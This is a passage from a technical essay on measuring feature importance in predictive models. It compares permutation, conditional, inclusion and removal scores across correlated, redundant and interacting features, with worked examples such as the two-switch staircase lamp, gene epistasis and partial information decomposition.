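Extrapolation explains only part of the increase. Strobl and colleagues attribute it both to shuffling and to how the trees are built, because trees tend to select correlated features. Each split in a random forest considers only a few randomly chosen features. If these include a proxy but not the feature it stands in for, the tree may split on the proxy, and the forest then relies on it even for realistic cases. Hooker and Mentch also accept that extrapolation alone cannot explain the higher scores when both correlated features have equal effects. They suggest that the forest also splits on the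 pair more often because their combined signal is stronger.

More data partly corrects this. In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of the correlated pair to 0.8, so the pair should have ranked below the features with a coefficient of 1. At low correlations, the forests ranked the pair too high in small samples but correctly in larger ones. At high correlations, more data reduced the error but did not eliminate it, even with 5,000 rows.

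So the findings are compatible. Weight splitting lowers the scores of features that share a fixed amount of information, while extrapolation and the choice of splits raise the scores of correlated features in flexible models. Which effect is larger depends on the number of overlapping features, the learning algorithm and the sample size, and an analyst cannot tell from the scores alone.

Whether a high score for a proxy is a mistake depends on the question being asked. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to a journal, calls this behaviour "not outright wrong" because there are different concepts of importance for correlated features. This defence is fair when the forest uses the proxy to predict real cases, but much weaker when the score comes from rows such as the pregnant men, for which the model will never have to make predictions.

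Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation as a remedy, but it doesn't rank features by their coefficients. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) found that ordinary shuffling inflated the scores of correlated features relative to uncorrelated ones. When each split considered three or eight features, conditional permutation did the reverse. The paper remarks that neither pattern agreed with the model that generated the data. But the factor 1 − r² predicts the conditional result, so that result is an error only if the analyst wants to recover the coefficients.

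Other measures fall between the two extremes. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat a threshold in the algorithm as a way to move the score towards either a feature's contribution given the others or its overall association with the target. Ewald and colleagues discuss relative feature importance, in which the analyst chooses which features to condition on. Choosing none gives ordinary shuffling, and choosing all the others gives conditional resampling.

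### The double robustness of conditional importance

Conditional resampling requires the analyst to estimate how each feature depends on the others, and a poor estimate can bring back the impossible combinations. Burk and colleagues' package includes several samplers. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, so it is fast but works only with continuous features. Others use trees or forests and can also handle categorical features, but the most flexible takes longer to run.

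A common method replaces X_j with its prediction from the other features plus a prediction error taken from a randomly chosen row. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that this works if the errors are independent of the other features, as they are for jointly normal data. It fails for W and Z = 3W² + δ, the pair from Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulation. Because Z gives the size of W but not its sign, the best prediction of W from Z is always 0. The prediction error is then W itself, so the method just shuffles W.

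In the same paper, which first appeared in 2025, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that conditional importance is doubly robust for a feature that adds no information about the target once the others are known. Under some regularity conditions, the score of such a feature converges to 0 if either the sampler or the fitted model is good enough. If the sampler is accurate, the resampled values are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, so even a bad model has the same expected loss on both. If the model has learned to ignore the feature, unrealistic values don't change its predictions.

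LOCO has no such protection, because the errors of its two separately trained models may not cancel. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for a linear model with jointly normal features, the expected error for an irrelevant feature shrinks in proportion to 1/n with LOCO and 1/n² with conditional importance, where n is the number of training rows.

A follow-up paper, *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), extends this to smooth nonlinear models. An imperfect sampler introduces an error of the order of the model's remaining sensitivity to the irrelevant feature multiplied by the error in predicting that feature from the others. If both are small, their product is much smaller than either.

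But even when a score of 0 is reliable, a statistical test based on the score can have little power. *Semi-knockoffs* reports that in simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, tests based on importance scores, including conditional ones, were often too cautious to detect relevant features. The paper proposes a test that instead compares the model's losses on two resampled versions of the feature, only one of which uses information about the target.

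Double robustness also does not help redundant features. An accurate sampler still gives both blood tests a score of 0. Duplicates even weaken the protection, because ignoring either copy does not improve a model's predictions. If the model uses both, the score depends entirely on the sampler. In the extreme case of the model x₁ − x₂, an accurate sampler gives X₁ a score of 0, while one that ignores X₂ gives it a score of 2.

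### Which techniques share the bias of refitting?

If the fitted model is the conditional mean of the target, no technique can give a feature a lower score under squared error than refitting does. Once a technique has replaced X_j, the prediction depends only on the other features and on random draws that add no information about the target, so it cannot be more accurate than the best model without X_j.

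Averaging the feature out, conditional on the other features, reaches this limit exactly, and conditional resampling gives twice the limit. Both methods therefore fully share refitting's bias. An analyst who switches from LOCO to either one may save time or gain precision, but two near-duplicate features will still score near 0.

Shuffling and mean replacement usually give higher scores when features overlap, so a duplicate is less likely to hide an important feature. The scores still fall if the model splits weight between the duplicates. Both techniques also add error, because part of the score can come from combinations of values that the model would never encounter. A high score from either technique shows that the model responds to the feature, but not that the feature helps it predict real cases.

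With an imperfect model, the lower limit no longer holds. The earlier model f = 2X₁ omits the informative feature X₂, so every technique that keeps the model gives X₂ a score of 0, although its removal score is 1. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, can also omit informative features. Gregorutti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it tends to keep one of a set of correlated features at random and discard the rest. If it keeps only the first of the two blood tests, with its full weight of 1, shuffling gives that test a score of 6 and the other a score of 0, although the two always return the same reading.

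## Why does adding a feature alone understate features that work together?

A model with only one feature, X_j, must make the same prediction for all cases that share a value of X_j. Under squared error, the best such prediction is the average of the target Y over those cases, E[Y | X_j]. The inclusion score is the variance of this average, so it is high only if the average changes with X_j. If X_j raises Y in some cases and lowers it in others, depending on a second feature, these effects partly or wholly cancel in the average, and the score misses whatever cancels.

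### Joint effects that cancel completely

The staircase lamp follows the exclusive-or rule. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms measures predictive power in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Y is 1 half the time, so there is 1 bit to explain. Knowing only X₁ leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, because Y equals X₂ when X₁ is 0 and the opposite of X₂ when X₁ is 1. X₁ alone therefore provides 0 bits, and by symmetry so does X₂. Together they determine Y and provide the full bit.

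In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) give a continuous version with four clusters of points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. The two classes overlap perfectly along either axis alone, but a non-linear boundary separates them easily in the plane. They note that the problem extends to more than two bits. If Y records whether an odd number of n bits are 1, any n − 1 of the bits provide no information about it. Testing every pair of features would therefore miss such a rule when it involves three.

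Numerical features can cancel in the same way. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use the example Y = ZW + noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal variables. Y rises with Z when W is positive and falls when W is negative. The average of Y at Z = z is z × E[W], which is 0 for every z. Both inclusion scores are therefore 0, but together the two features explain Var(ZW) = 1, all of the variance except the noise. A more flexible single-feature model or a larger sample would not help, because the best prediction from Z alone is a constant.

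Z does affect the spread of Y. At Z = z, the variance of Y is z² plus the variance of the noise, so Y varies more when Z is far from 0. A score based on squared error doesn't capture this, but an analyst who looked for differences in spread could detect Z's effect without knowing anything about W.

### Joint effects that cancel partly

Complete cancellation depends on the distribution of the features as well as on the rule that connects them to the target. Suppose that Z and W both have mean m instead of 0, and write Z = m + Z′ and W = m + W′. Then

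ZW = m² + mZ′ + mW′ + Z′W′

Each feature now has its own term with variance m², and only the last term, with variance 1, requires both. The inclusion scores are m² each, and the joint power is 2m² + 1. When m = 1, each feature explains 1 unit of variance alone and the pair explains 3. When m = 3, each explains 9 and the pair explains 19, so the two inclusion scores cover about 95% of the joint power. This is why length and width are each informative about a room's floor area, even though area is their product. Lengths are positive, so for any given length, a greater width means a larger area.

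The logical AND of two fair bits is also a product, because Y = X₁X₂ is 1 only when both bits are 1. Each bit has a mean of ½, so the effects cancel only in part. Y is 1 in a quarter of cases, and its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If X₁ is 0, Y is certainly 0. If X₁ is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so X₁ alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and X₂ provides the same amount. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives the same figures. The two inclusion scores sum to 0.623 bits, which is 0.189 bits less than the two features provide together. An analyst who ranked features by these scores would find both features but undervalue the pair by about a quarter.

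### Complementary features without an interaction

In the examples so far, the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Features can also be complementary when the target is a plain weighted sum. Let

Y = X₂ − 0.7X₁

with no noise, where X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7. The covariance of X₁ with Y is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so X₁ has an inclusion score of 0. The variance of Y is 1 + 0.49 − 0.98 = 0.51. The covariance of X₂ with Y is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so X₂ alone explains 0.51² = 0.26. Both features together explain the full 0.51. Adding X₁, which is uncorrelated with the target, nearly doubles the explained variance.

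Rearranging the equation as X₂ = Y + 0.7X₁ shows why X₁ helps. X₂ is the target plus a disturbance, 0.7X₁, which a model with both features can subtract. Similarly, a scale that weighs patients in their clothes gives body weight plus the weight of the clothes. The weight of the clothes may be unrelated to body weight, but knowing it lets a nurse correct the reading.

A feature like X₁ is a suppressor variable. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* calls this case classical suppression. It uses the term reciprocal suppression when two features both correlate positively with the target but negatively with each other, like the earlier pair with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of −0.5.

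Correlated features can be complementary in classification too. In one of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, two classes are centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A classifier that uses one feature with a threshold at 0 gets 16% of the points wrong. If the features are independent within each class, using both lowers the error to 8%. Using both hardly helps if their correlation within each class is close to 1, but separates the classes almost perfectly if it is close to −1. Each feature has the same distribution in all three cases, so no score calculated from one feature at a time can distinguish the cases.

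Some researchers think a suppressor should score zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, adopt a tentative definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They criticise methods that give suppressors a positive score, including permutation importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that although a suppressor can improve predictions by supplying side information about noise, it does not explain how the inputs relate to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds the practical concern that changing a suppressor in the real world can have no effect on the target.

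This is reasonable for the clothes, since taking off a coat doesn't change a patient's body weight. But the same definition excludes both staircase switches, because neither alone is associated with the state of the lamp, even though flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. An analyst therefore can't tell from an inclusion score of 0 whether changing the feature would change the target.

### Shared information and proxies

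Inclusion scores can also be too high in total. Take the linear model Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + noise again, with jointly normal features of variance 1 and correlation r. By the same substitution as before, the best prediction from X₁ alone is (b₁ + rb₂)X₁, so

Inclusion score of X₁ = (b₁ + r·b₂)²

The term r·b₂ is the part of X₂'s effect that X₁ picks up through the correlation. X₂ likewise picks up part of X₁'s effect, so both scores include the shared information. With b₁ = b₂ = 1, the results are as follows.

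| Correlation r | Inclusion score of each feature | Sum of the two scores | Joint power of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.61 | 7.22 | 3.8 |

The sum of the scores is 1 + r times the joint power. It approaches twice the joint power as r approaches 1, and falls to a small fraction of it as r approaches −1. If the coefficients are 1 and −1 instead, the effects of positive and negative correlation are reversed. A feature becomes a classical suppressor when b₁ = −r·b₂, so that its own effect exactly offsets what it picks up from the other feature.

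The double counting has no such limit with more than two overlapping features. Each of the ten noisy measurements of one signal has an inclusion score of 0.5, so the scores sum to 5, but the measurements together have a power of only 0.91. Anyone who read the scores as shares of the target's variance would conclude that the measurements explained five times that variance.

A proxy gets credit in the same way. If b₁ = 0, X₁ has no effect of its own, but its inclusion score is r²b₂². With b₂ = 1 and r = 0.9, X₁ scores 0.81, and X₂, the feature it stands in for, scores 1. If the target also depends on an independent feature X₃ with a coefficient of 0.5, X₃ scores 0.25 and ranks below X₁. Yet a model that already has X₂ gains 0.25 from X₃ and nothing from X₁.

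This credit is useful to a hospital looking for a cheap substitute for an expensive test. But a proxy used alone predicts no better than the feature it stands in for. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen add a proxy for Z to their product example. Like Z, the proxy has an inclusion score of 0, even though it helps predict Y when a model has W but not Z.

### Screening features one at a time

This understatement matters most when analysts use single-feature scores to decide which features to discard before training a model. Guyon and Elisseeff describe this practice in studies of gene activity, which typically had fewer than 100 patients but between 6,000 and 60,000 variables. Ranking variables one at a time requires only one score for each and is less prone to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

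The screen can discard features that would have been valuable together. Suppose two of 10,000 genes determine a disease by exclusive-or, and researchers keep the 1,000 genes with the highest scores. In a finite sample, the two genes' scores differ from 0 only by chance, so each gene has about a 10% chance of being kept, and both are kept about 1% of the time. If either gene is discarded, no later model can recover the rule.

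Testing all pairs instead is difficult. Ten thousand genes form about 50 million pairs. If each gene is 0 or 1 with equal probability and there are 100 patients, the best of 50 million useless pairs will predict the disease correctly in about three-quarters of the patients by chance. Single-feature screening avoids most of this risk, but it can't find joint effects that cancel out when each feature is tested alone.

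Guyon and Elisseeff recommend that analysts who suspect interdependence add products of features to the data. In the Z and W example, a ZW column would have an inclusion score of 1. Adding products requires some idea of which features to multiply, or enough data to try many. Another option is Relief, a screening algorithm from 1992 that compares each case with its nearest neighbours in its own class and in the other class. It raises a feature's score when a case and its neighbour from the other class differ in that feature. For the staircase lamp, the nearest case with the opposite lamp state differs in one switch, so both switches gain points over many cases. But Relief doesn't distinguish redundant features from one another, and it can be unreliable in small samples.

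### How common are purely joint effects?

Genetics provides some of the best evidence on this question. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare many people's genomes and test one genetic variant at a time for an association with a disease or trait, which amounts to univariate screening. Epistasis occurs when the effect of one variant depends on another. *GAMETES* calls epistasis pure when none of the variants involved has an effect of its own.

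*An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* simulates pure epistasis between two places in the genome. Each person has one of three genotypes at each place. The simulation uses the following disease risks, where K is the average risk.

| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | 4K |
| Aa | 0 | 2K | 0 |
| aa | 4K | 0 | 0 |

If the versions B and b are equally common, a quarter of people are BB, half are Bb and a quarter are bb. The average risk is then K in every row, so the first genotype alone does not predict risk. But if the frequency of b falls from 50% to 40%, the average risks become 0.64K for AA, 0.96K for Aa and 1.44K for aa. People with aa then have more than twice the risk of people with AA, and a large enough single-variant study would detect the difference. Nothing keeps the frequencies of real variants at the exact values that produce cancellation,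 which is a reason to expect purely joint effects to be rare.

A large experiment on yeast supports this. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) crossed a laboratory strain with a vineyard strain and genotyped 4,390 offspring at about 28,000 variable sites. They measured each offspring's growth under 20 conditions, at least twice per condition. They then searched all pairs of sites for interactions, including pairs in which neither site had an effect alone, so the search could have found purely joint effects.

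It found 205 interactions. In 153 of them, both sites also had significant effects of their own, in 36 only one did, and in 16 neither did. So at least one site in the pair was detectable alone in 92% of the interactions. For the median trait, pairwise interactions together explained about 9% of the variation in growth, compared with 43% for the separate effects. The largest single interaction explained 3.3%, while the largest separate effect explained 26%.

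The search could miss weak interactions, and those it found accounted for only about 40% of the estimated interaction variance. But Bloom and colleagues also estimated the total contribution of interactions without identifying individual pairs. Interactions that involved at least one site with a significant effect of its own captured about as much variance as interactions among all pairs, so a large number of undetected pure interactions is unlikely. Crossing two strains also favoured cancellation, because each offspring has a roughly even chance of inheriting either parent's version of a site, as with the fair bits. The study is a poor test for suppressors, which require correlated features, because most pairs of sites in such a cross are nearly independent.

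A study of gene activity in yeast, *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression*, found 387 interacting pairs, of which only three met strict criteria for being purely joint. In all three, offspring with one version from each parent had similar levels of gene activity, and these differed from the levels in offspring with both versions from the same parent. This is the exclusive-or pattern, so such effects do occur in real data.

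The evidence on humans is harder to interpret. Mackay and Moore (2014), in *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, argue that geneticists who dismiss epistasis do so because of a misconception, and that studying it is likely to be crucial for predicting complex diseases. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports significant contributions from interactions between pairs of variants for all 25 traits it analysed in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. But epistasis can be common even if pure epistasis is rare. Most interactions may resemble AND, where each feature has a visible effect alone, and a screen finds both but underestimates their joint effect.

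The search methods also limit what researchers can find. *Open problems in human trait genetics* notes that a million variants form about half a trillion pairs, so only strong interactions would stand out from chance. Many researchers narrow the search to variants with known effects. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* tested variants that were already significant alone in about 300,000 people and found 16 whose effects depended on the rest of the genome. In *Searching for gene-gene interactions through variance quantitative trait loci*, Lin (2024) warns that this kind of restriction can miss interactions between variants that have no significant effects alone. Lin instead looked for variants associated with the spread of a trait, using a discovery sample of 86,536 people from the Taiwan Biobank. That approach could detect a variant that acts like Z in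 the product example, which has an inclusion score of 0.

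## When does each family give the higher score, and when do both fail?

Overlap lowers a feature's removal score, and joint effects lower its inclusion score. Both can apply to the same feature, because it may share information with one feature and work jointly with another. Which score is higher depends on whether overlap or joint effects are stronger.

### The gap between the two scores

Let R stand for all the features except X_j. The definitions of the two scores imply that, under any loss,

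Removal score − inclusion score = v(all features) − v({j}) − v(R)

This gap is positive when X_j and the other features predict more together than X_j alone plus the others as a group without it, and negative when they predict less. If there are only two features, both have the same gap.

Under cross-entropy, predictive power is mutual information. The inclusion score is therefore I(Y; X_j), and the removal score is I(Y; X_j | R), the information that X_j provides about Y when R is already known. The chain rule of information gives two ways to count what X_j tells about Y and R together:

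I(X_j; Y, R) = I(X_j; R) + I(X_j; Y | R)

I(X_j; Y, R) = I(X_j; Y) + I(X_j; R | Y)

The right-hand sides must be equal, and rearranging them gives

Removal score − inclusion score = I(X_j; R | Y) − I(X_j; R)

I(X_j; R) measures how strongly X_j is associated with the other features across all cases, and I(X_j; R | Y) measures the average strength of that association among cases with the same target value. Removal gives the higher score if the second quantity is larger.

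The two switches of the staircase lamp are independent overall, so I(X₁; X₂) = 0. But once we know whether the lamp is on, the position of one switch reveals that of the other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Y) = 1 bit and the gap is +1. If Y is instead a fair bit and both features are copies of it, the features share 1 bit overall. Neither feature varies among cases with the same Y, so I(X₁; X₂ | Y) = 0 and the gap is −1.

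Correlation between features therefore does not by itself determine which score is higher. In the linear example with two normal features and coefficients of 1, the removal score minus the inclusion score under squared error is −2r(1 + r), where r is the correlation. Inclusion gives the higher score when r is positive, and removal does when r is negative.

For two features under cross-entropy, the gap is the interaction information, which McGill introduced in 1954. Redundancy and synergy (complementary information) can occur together, as Williams and Beer showed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that researchers traditionally treated them as mutually exclusive, taking one sign of the interaction information to indicate redundancy and the other to indicate synergy.

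They also showed that interaction information is hard to interpret for more than two features. It equals +1 bit both for a lamp with three switches, where the features are purely complementary, and for three copies of the target, where they are purely redundant. The gap between removal and inclusion avoids this problem because it compares one feature with all the others as a block. It is +1 bit for each of the three switches and −1 bit for each of the three copies.

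### Unique, redundant and complementary information

Williams and Beer proposed a partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two features provide about a target into four parts. Each feature has some unique information, which the other lacks. Redundant information is available from either feature, and complementary information only from both together. The two scores then count different parts:

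Inclusion score of X₁ = unique information of X₁ + redundant information

Removal score of X₁ = unique information of X₁ + complementary information

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap is the complementary information minus the redundant information.

These equations do not determine the size of the parts. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) explain in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* that classical information theory supplies three quantities (the information from each feature alone and from both together), but there are four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the parts before calculating the rest.

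For each possible outcome of the target, Williams and Beer take the amount of information that each feature provides about that outcome and keep the smaller amount. They define redundancy as the average of these smaller amounts over the outcomes.

Wollstadt and colleagues instead use a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. The unique information of X₁ is the lowest removal score that X₁ has in any joint distribution where each feature, taken separately, has the same relationship with the target as in the real data.

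The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a patient has infection A, infection B or neither, with equal probability, and each infection has a perfect test. Each test provides 0.918 bits of information alone and 0.667 bits when the other result is known. Together they provide 1.585 bits.

| Definition | Unique to each test | Redundant | Complementary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.333 | 0.585 | 0.333 | −0.252 |
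| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0 | −0.252 |

Both definitions reproduce the gap, as any valid definition must. But the tests have a substantial joint effect under one definition and none under the other.

The best-known objection to Williams and Beer's definition concerns two independent coin tosses. Let Y record both results, and let each feature record one of them. Most people would say the features have nothing in common. However, each feature provides 1 bit about every outcome of Y, and the definition counts the smaller of the two amounts as redundant, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The definition depends only on how much information each feature provides about an outcome, regardless of whether it is the same information.

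This objection and others led to many alternatives. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no general consensus on the best one. Some disagreement is unavoidable. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all three of the following appealing properties, which ordinary mutual information has. The first is that no part is negative. The second is that relabelling a variable's values changes nothing. The third is a chain rule, under which the redundant information about a two-part target equals the redundant information about one part plus that about the other part when the first is known.

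An analyst can therefore measure the gap without taking a side in this dispute, but must choose a contested definition to split the gap into redundant and complementary information.

### When the features are independent

For two kinds of data, theory fixes which score is higher. To see why, suppose that a model already has the features in a set S, and consider how the gain from adding X_j changes if another feature, X_k, joins S first. The argument that produced the gap formula now gives

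I(Y; X_j | S, X_k) − I(Y; X_j | S) = I(X_j; X_k | Y, S) − I(X_j; X_k | S)

If the features are mutually independent, the last term is 0. The term before it cannot be negative, so the gain from X_j never falls as other features join. It is smallest when X_j is added first and largest when X_j is added last. Shapley importance averages the gain over all orders, so it must lie between the two:

Inclusion score ≤ Shapley importance ≤ removal score

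A function is supermodular if the gain from adding a feature never falls as the set of other features grows. When features are added one at a time, their gains add up to the total predictive power. Under supermodularity, each gain is at least the feature's inclusion score and at most its removal score, so the inclusion scores sum to at most the total and the removal scores to at least the total.

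The inclusion score can be higher than the removal score even when every pair of features is independent. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, and let Y equal X₃. Every pair of features is independent, but X₁ and X₂ together determine X₃. The inclusion score of X₃ is therefore 1 bit and its removal score is 0, the reverse of the order for mutually independent features.

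The result for independent features also holds under squared error. The best prediction splits into uncorrelated pieces, one for each feature, each pair, each set of three, and so on. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, write σ_u² for the variance of the piece that belongs to the set u. The predictive power v(S) is the sum of these variances over all sets u contained in S. The inclusion score of X_j is then the variance of its own piece, and its removal score is the total variance of all the pieces that involve it. The removal score therefore exceeds the inclusion score by the total variance of the pieces that involve X_j and at least one other feature, which can't be negative.

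In the product example ZW with means of 1, the two separate pieces and the joint piece each have a variance of 1, so each feature has an inclusion score of 1 and a removal score of 2.

Engineers have long used both quantities, in the form of Sobol' indices, in sensitivity analysis, which examines how uncertainty in the inputs of a computer simulation affects its output. An input's first-order index is its inclusion score divided by the variance of the output, and its total index is its removal score divided by the same variance. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that the population quantity LOCO estimates is the total index before this division.

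In *Sobol' indices and Shapley value* (2014), Owen proved that Shapley importance lies between the two indices when the inputs are independent. It splits each joint piece equally among its features, so the Shapley importance of X_j is the sum of σ_u²/|u| over all sets u that contain X_j, where |u| is the number of features in u. A joint piece involves at least two features, so each receives at most half of it. This leads to the tighter upper limit in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), which is the average of the inclusion and removal scores. Z and W reach this limit, with a Shapley importance of 1.5 each. Each switch of a three-switch lamp stays below it, because its Shapley importance is a third of the total predictive power and the average of its two scores is half of the total.

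These limits can save a lot of computation. With 20 independent features, an analyst can calculate both scores for every feature from 41 fitted models: 20 with one feature, 20 with 19 features and one with all 20. An exact Shapley calculation by refitting would require a model for each of the roughly one million subsets. If a feature's two scores are close together, they give a close estimate of its Shapley importance without that calculation.

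The order is less predictable when features are correlated. For a linear model with two correlated normal inputs, *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) reports that Shapley importance still lies between the two scores, but that either score can be the lower one.

### When the features are independent given the target

Now suppose that the features may be associated overall but are mutually independent among cases with the same target value. This is the assumption behind naive Bayes classifiers. It holds, for example, for several medical tests that detect the same disease and make unrelated errors. The term I(X_j; X_k | Y, S) is then 0, so the gain from X_j never rises as other features join, and the order is reversed:

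Removal score ≤ Shapley importance ≤ inclusion score

A function with this property is submodular. The two infection tests are an example. The patient's diagnosis determines both results, so the tests are not associated once the diagnosis is known.

This result depends on the loss, unlike the result for independent features. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease and that two tests with independent errors are each correct 90% of the time, both for patients who have the disease and for those who don't. Under cross-entropy, each test has an inclusion score of 0.025 bits and a slightly lower removal score of 0.022 bits. Under squared error, each test has an inclusion score of 6.6% of the variance in disease status. The two tests together explain 36%, so each has a removal score of 29.4%, more than four times its inclusion score.

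This happens because the disease is rare. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to only 8%, while a second raises it to 45%. The second increase counts for much more under squared error because it is larger in absolute terms. Cross-entropy uses logarithms of probabilities, and each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. An analyst who scores predicted probabilities by squared error could therefore conclude that these tests are strongly complementary, while one who uses cross-entropy on the same data would find them mildly redundant.

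Real data sets seldom meet either condition exactly, and which score is higher can differ between features. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, describe a model of house prices based on location. Longitude and latitude together pinpoint the house, so they are highly predictive in combination with the other features. They are of limited use alone, so inclusion would understate their importance. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone, but the coordinates imply it, so removal would understate its importance.

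### The two-feature examples compared

The table below gives the scores for pairs of features from this and earlier examples. A single number in a score column applies to both features.

| Example | Inclusion scores | Removal scores | Sum of inclusion | Sum of removal | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin tosses, both recorded in Y (bits) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact copies of Y (bits) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
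| Two infection tests (bits) | 0.918 | 0.667 | 1.837 | 1.333 | 1.585 |
| Exclusive-or (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical AND (bits) | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Linear, correlation 0.5 (variance) | 2.25 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Linear, correlation −0.5 (variance) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Suppressor, Y = X₂ − 0.7X₁ (variance) | 0 and 0.26 | 0.25 and 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

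In every row, the inclusion and removal scores together add up to twice the true total, apart from rounding, because the inclusion scores sum to v({1}) + v({2}) and the removal scores sum to 2v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}). So with two features, when one family's scores sum to less than the true total, the other's exceed it by the same amount. The excess arises because inclusion counts the information in exact copies twice and removal does the same with the joint effect of the switches.

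Removal can count the same information more than once, which is easy to overlook because analysts mostly hear that removal scores are too low. If a lamp has ten switches and each one reverses its state, every switch has a removal score of 1 bit. The scores sum to 10 bits, although the state of the lamp contains only 1. Each score is correct, because if any one switch is unknown, the other nine give no information about the lamp. But the scores are not shares of a total, so an analyst who divided each by their sum and reported that every switch provides a tenth of the predictive power would misstate what removal measures.

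With more than two features, the two families' errors no longer have to cancel out. For the ten noisy measurements of one signal, the inclusion scores sum to 5 and the removal scores to 0.09, while the true total is 0.91.

### Features that both families miss

Both scores can be 0 for a feature that matters. Suppose a building's computer logs the position of the first staircase switch, so the data contain X₁, X₂ and X₃, an exact copy of X₁. The target Y is still the state of the lamp.

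| Feature | Inclusion score (bits) | Removal score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, first switch | 0 | 0 |
| X₂, second switch | 0 | 1 |
| X₃, copy of the first switch | 0 | 0 |

X₁ alone gives no information about the lamp, because its effect depends on X₂. Removing X₁ loses no information, because X₃ replaces it. The same is true of X₃. An analyst who kept every feature with a positive score on either measure would keep only X₂, which predicts nothing by itself, and would lose the whole bit of information about the lamp.

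If the computer also logs the second switch, the data contain two identical features for each switch. All four features then have inclusion and removal scores of 0, although together they determine the state of the lamp.

If X₁ is compared with the other features as a block, a decomposition without negative parts gives it no unique, redundant or complementary information, because both its scores are 0. One therefore has to treat X₂ and X₃ separately. Williams and Beer's decomposition for three features has 18 parts, including one for information that is available either from X₁ and X₂ together or from X₂ and X₃ together. By their definition, this part contains the entire bit. But the number of parts grows too quickly for this to work in general, exceeding 5 × 10²² with eight features.

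Simpler checks work when an analyst knows which features to test together. Removing X₁ and X₃ together loses 1 bit, and adding X₁ and X₂ together to an empty model gains 1 bit. Molnar's procedure, which recalculates the removal scores after each deletion, also avoids this loss because X₁'s score rises from 0 to 1 once its copy is deleted.

Both measures can also miss an important feature when it has a close proxy rather than an exact copy. In the product example with a proxy for Z, every inclusion score is 0. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give removal scores of 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for the proxy, where ρ is the correlation between Z and the proxy. At ρ = 0.99, the removal score of Z is only 0.02, so Z looks almost useless on both measures even though the target depends on it as much as on W.

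Complete failure of this kind is probably uncommon, because it requires a joint effect that leaves no visible trace in either feature alone, and the yeast experiments found few of those. But near-duplicates are common in many data sets, and when a feature has one, removal does little to reveal the joint effects that inclusion misses.

### Why equal scores can hide both effects

Independent features with additive effects have equal removal and inclusion scores. But equal scores do not prove that features are independent and additive, because redundant and complementary information can cancel in the difference between the two scores. Williams and Beer showed this with an example that has half a bit of each, by their definition.

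A clearer case uses three independent fair bits, A, B and C. Feature X₁ consists of A and B, and feature X₂ consists of A and C. The target consists of A and whether B and C differ. Either feature alone reveals A, which is 1 bit. Together they reveal both parts of the target, which is 2 bits. Each feature therefore has an inclusion score of 1 and a removal score of 2 − 1 = 1.

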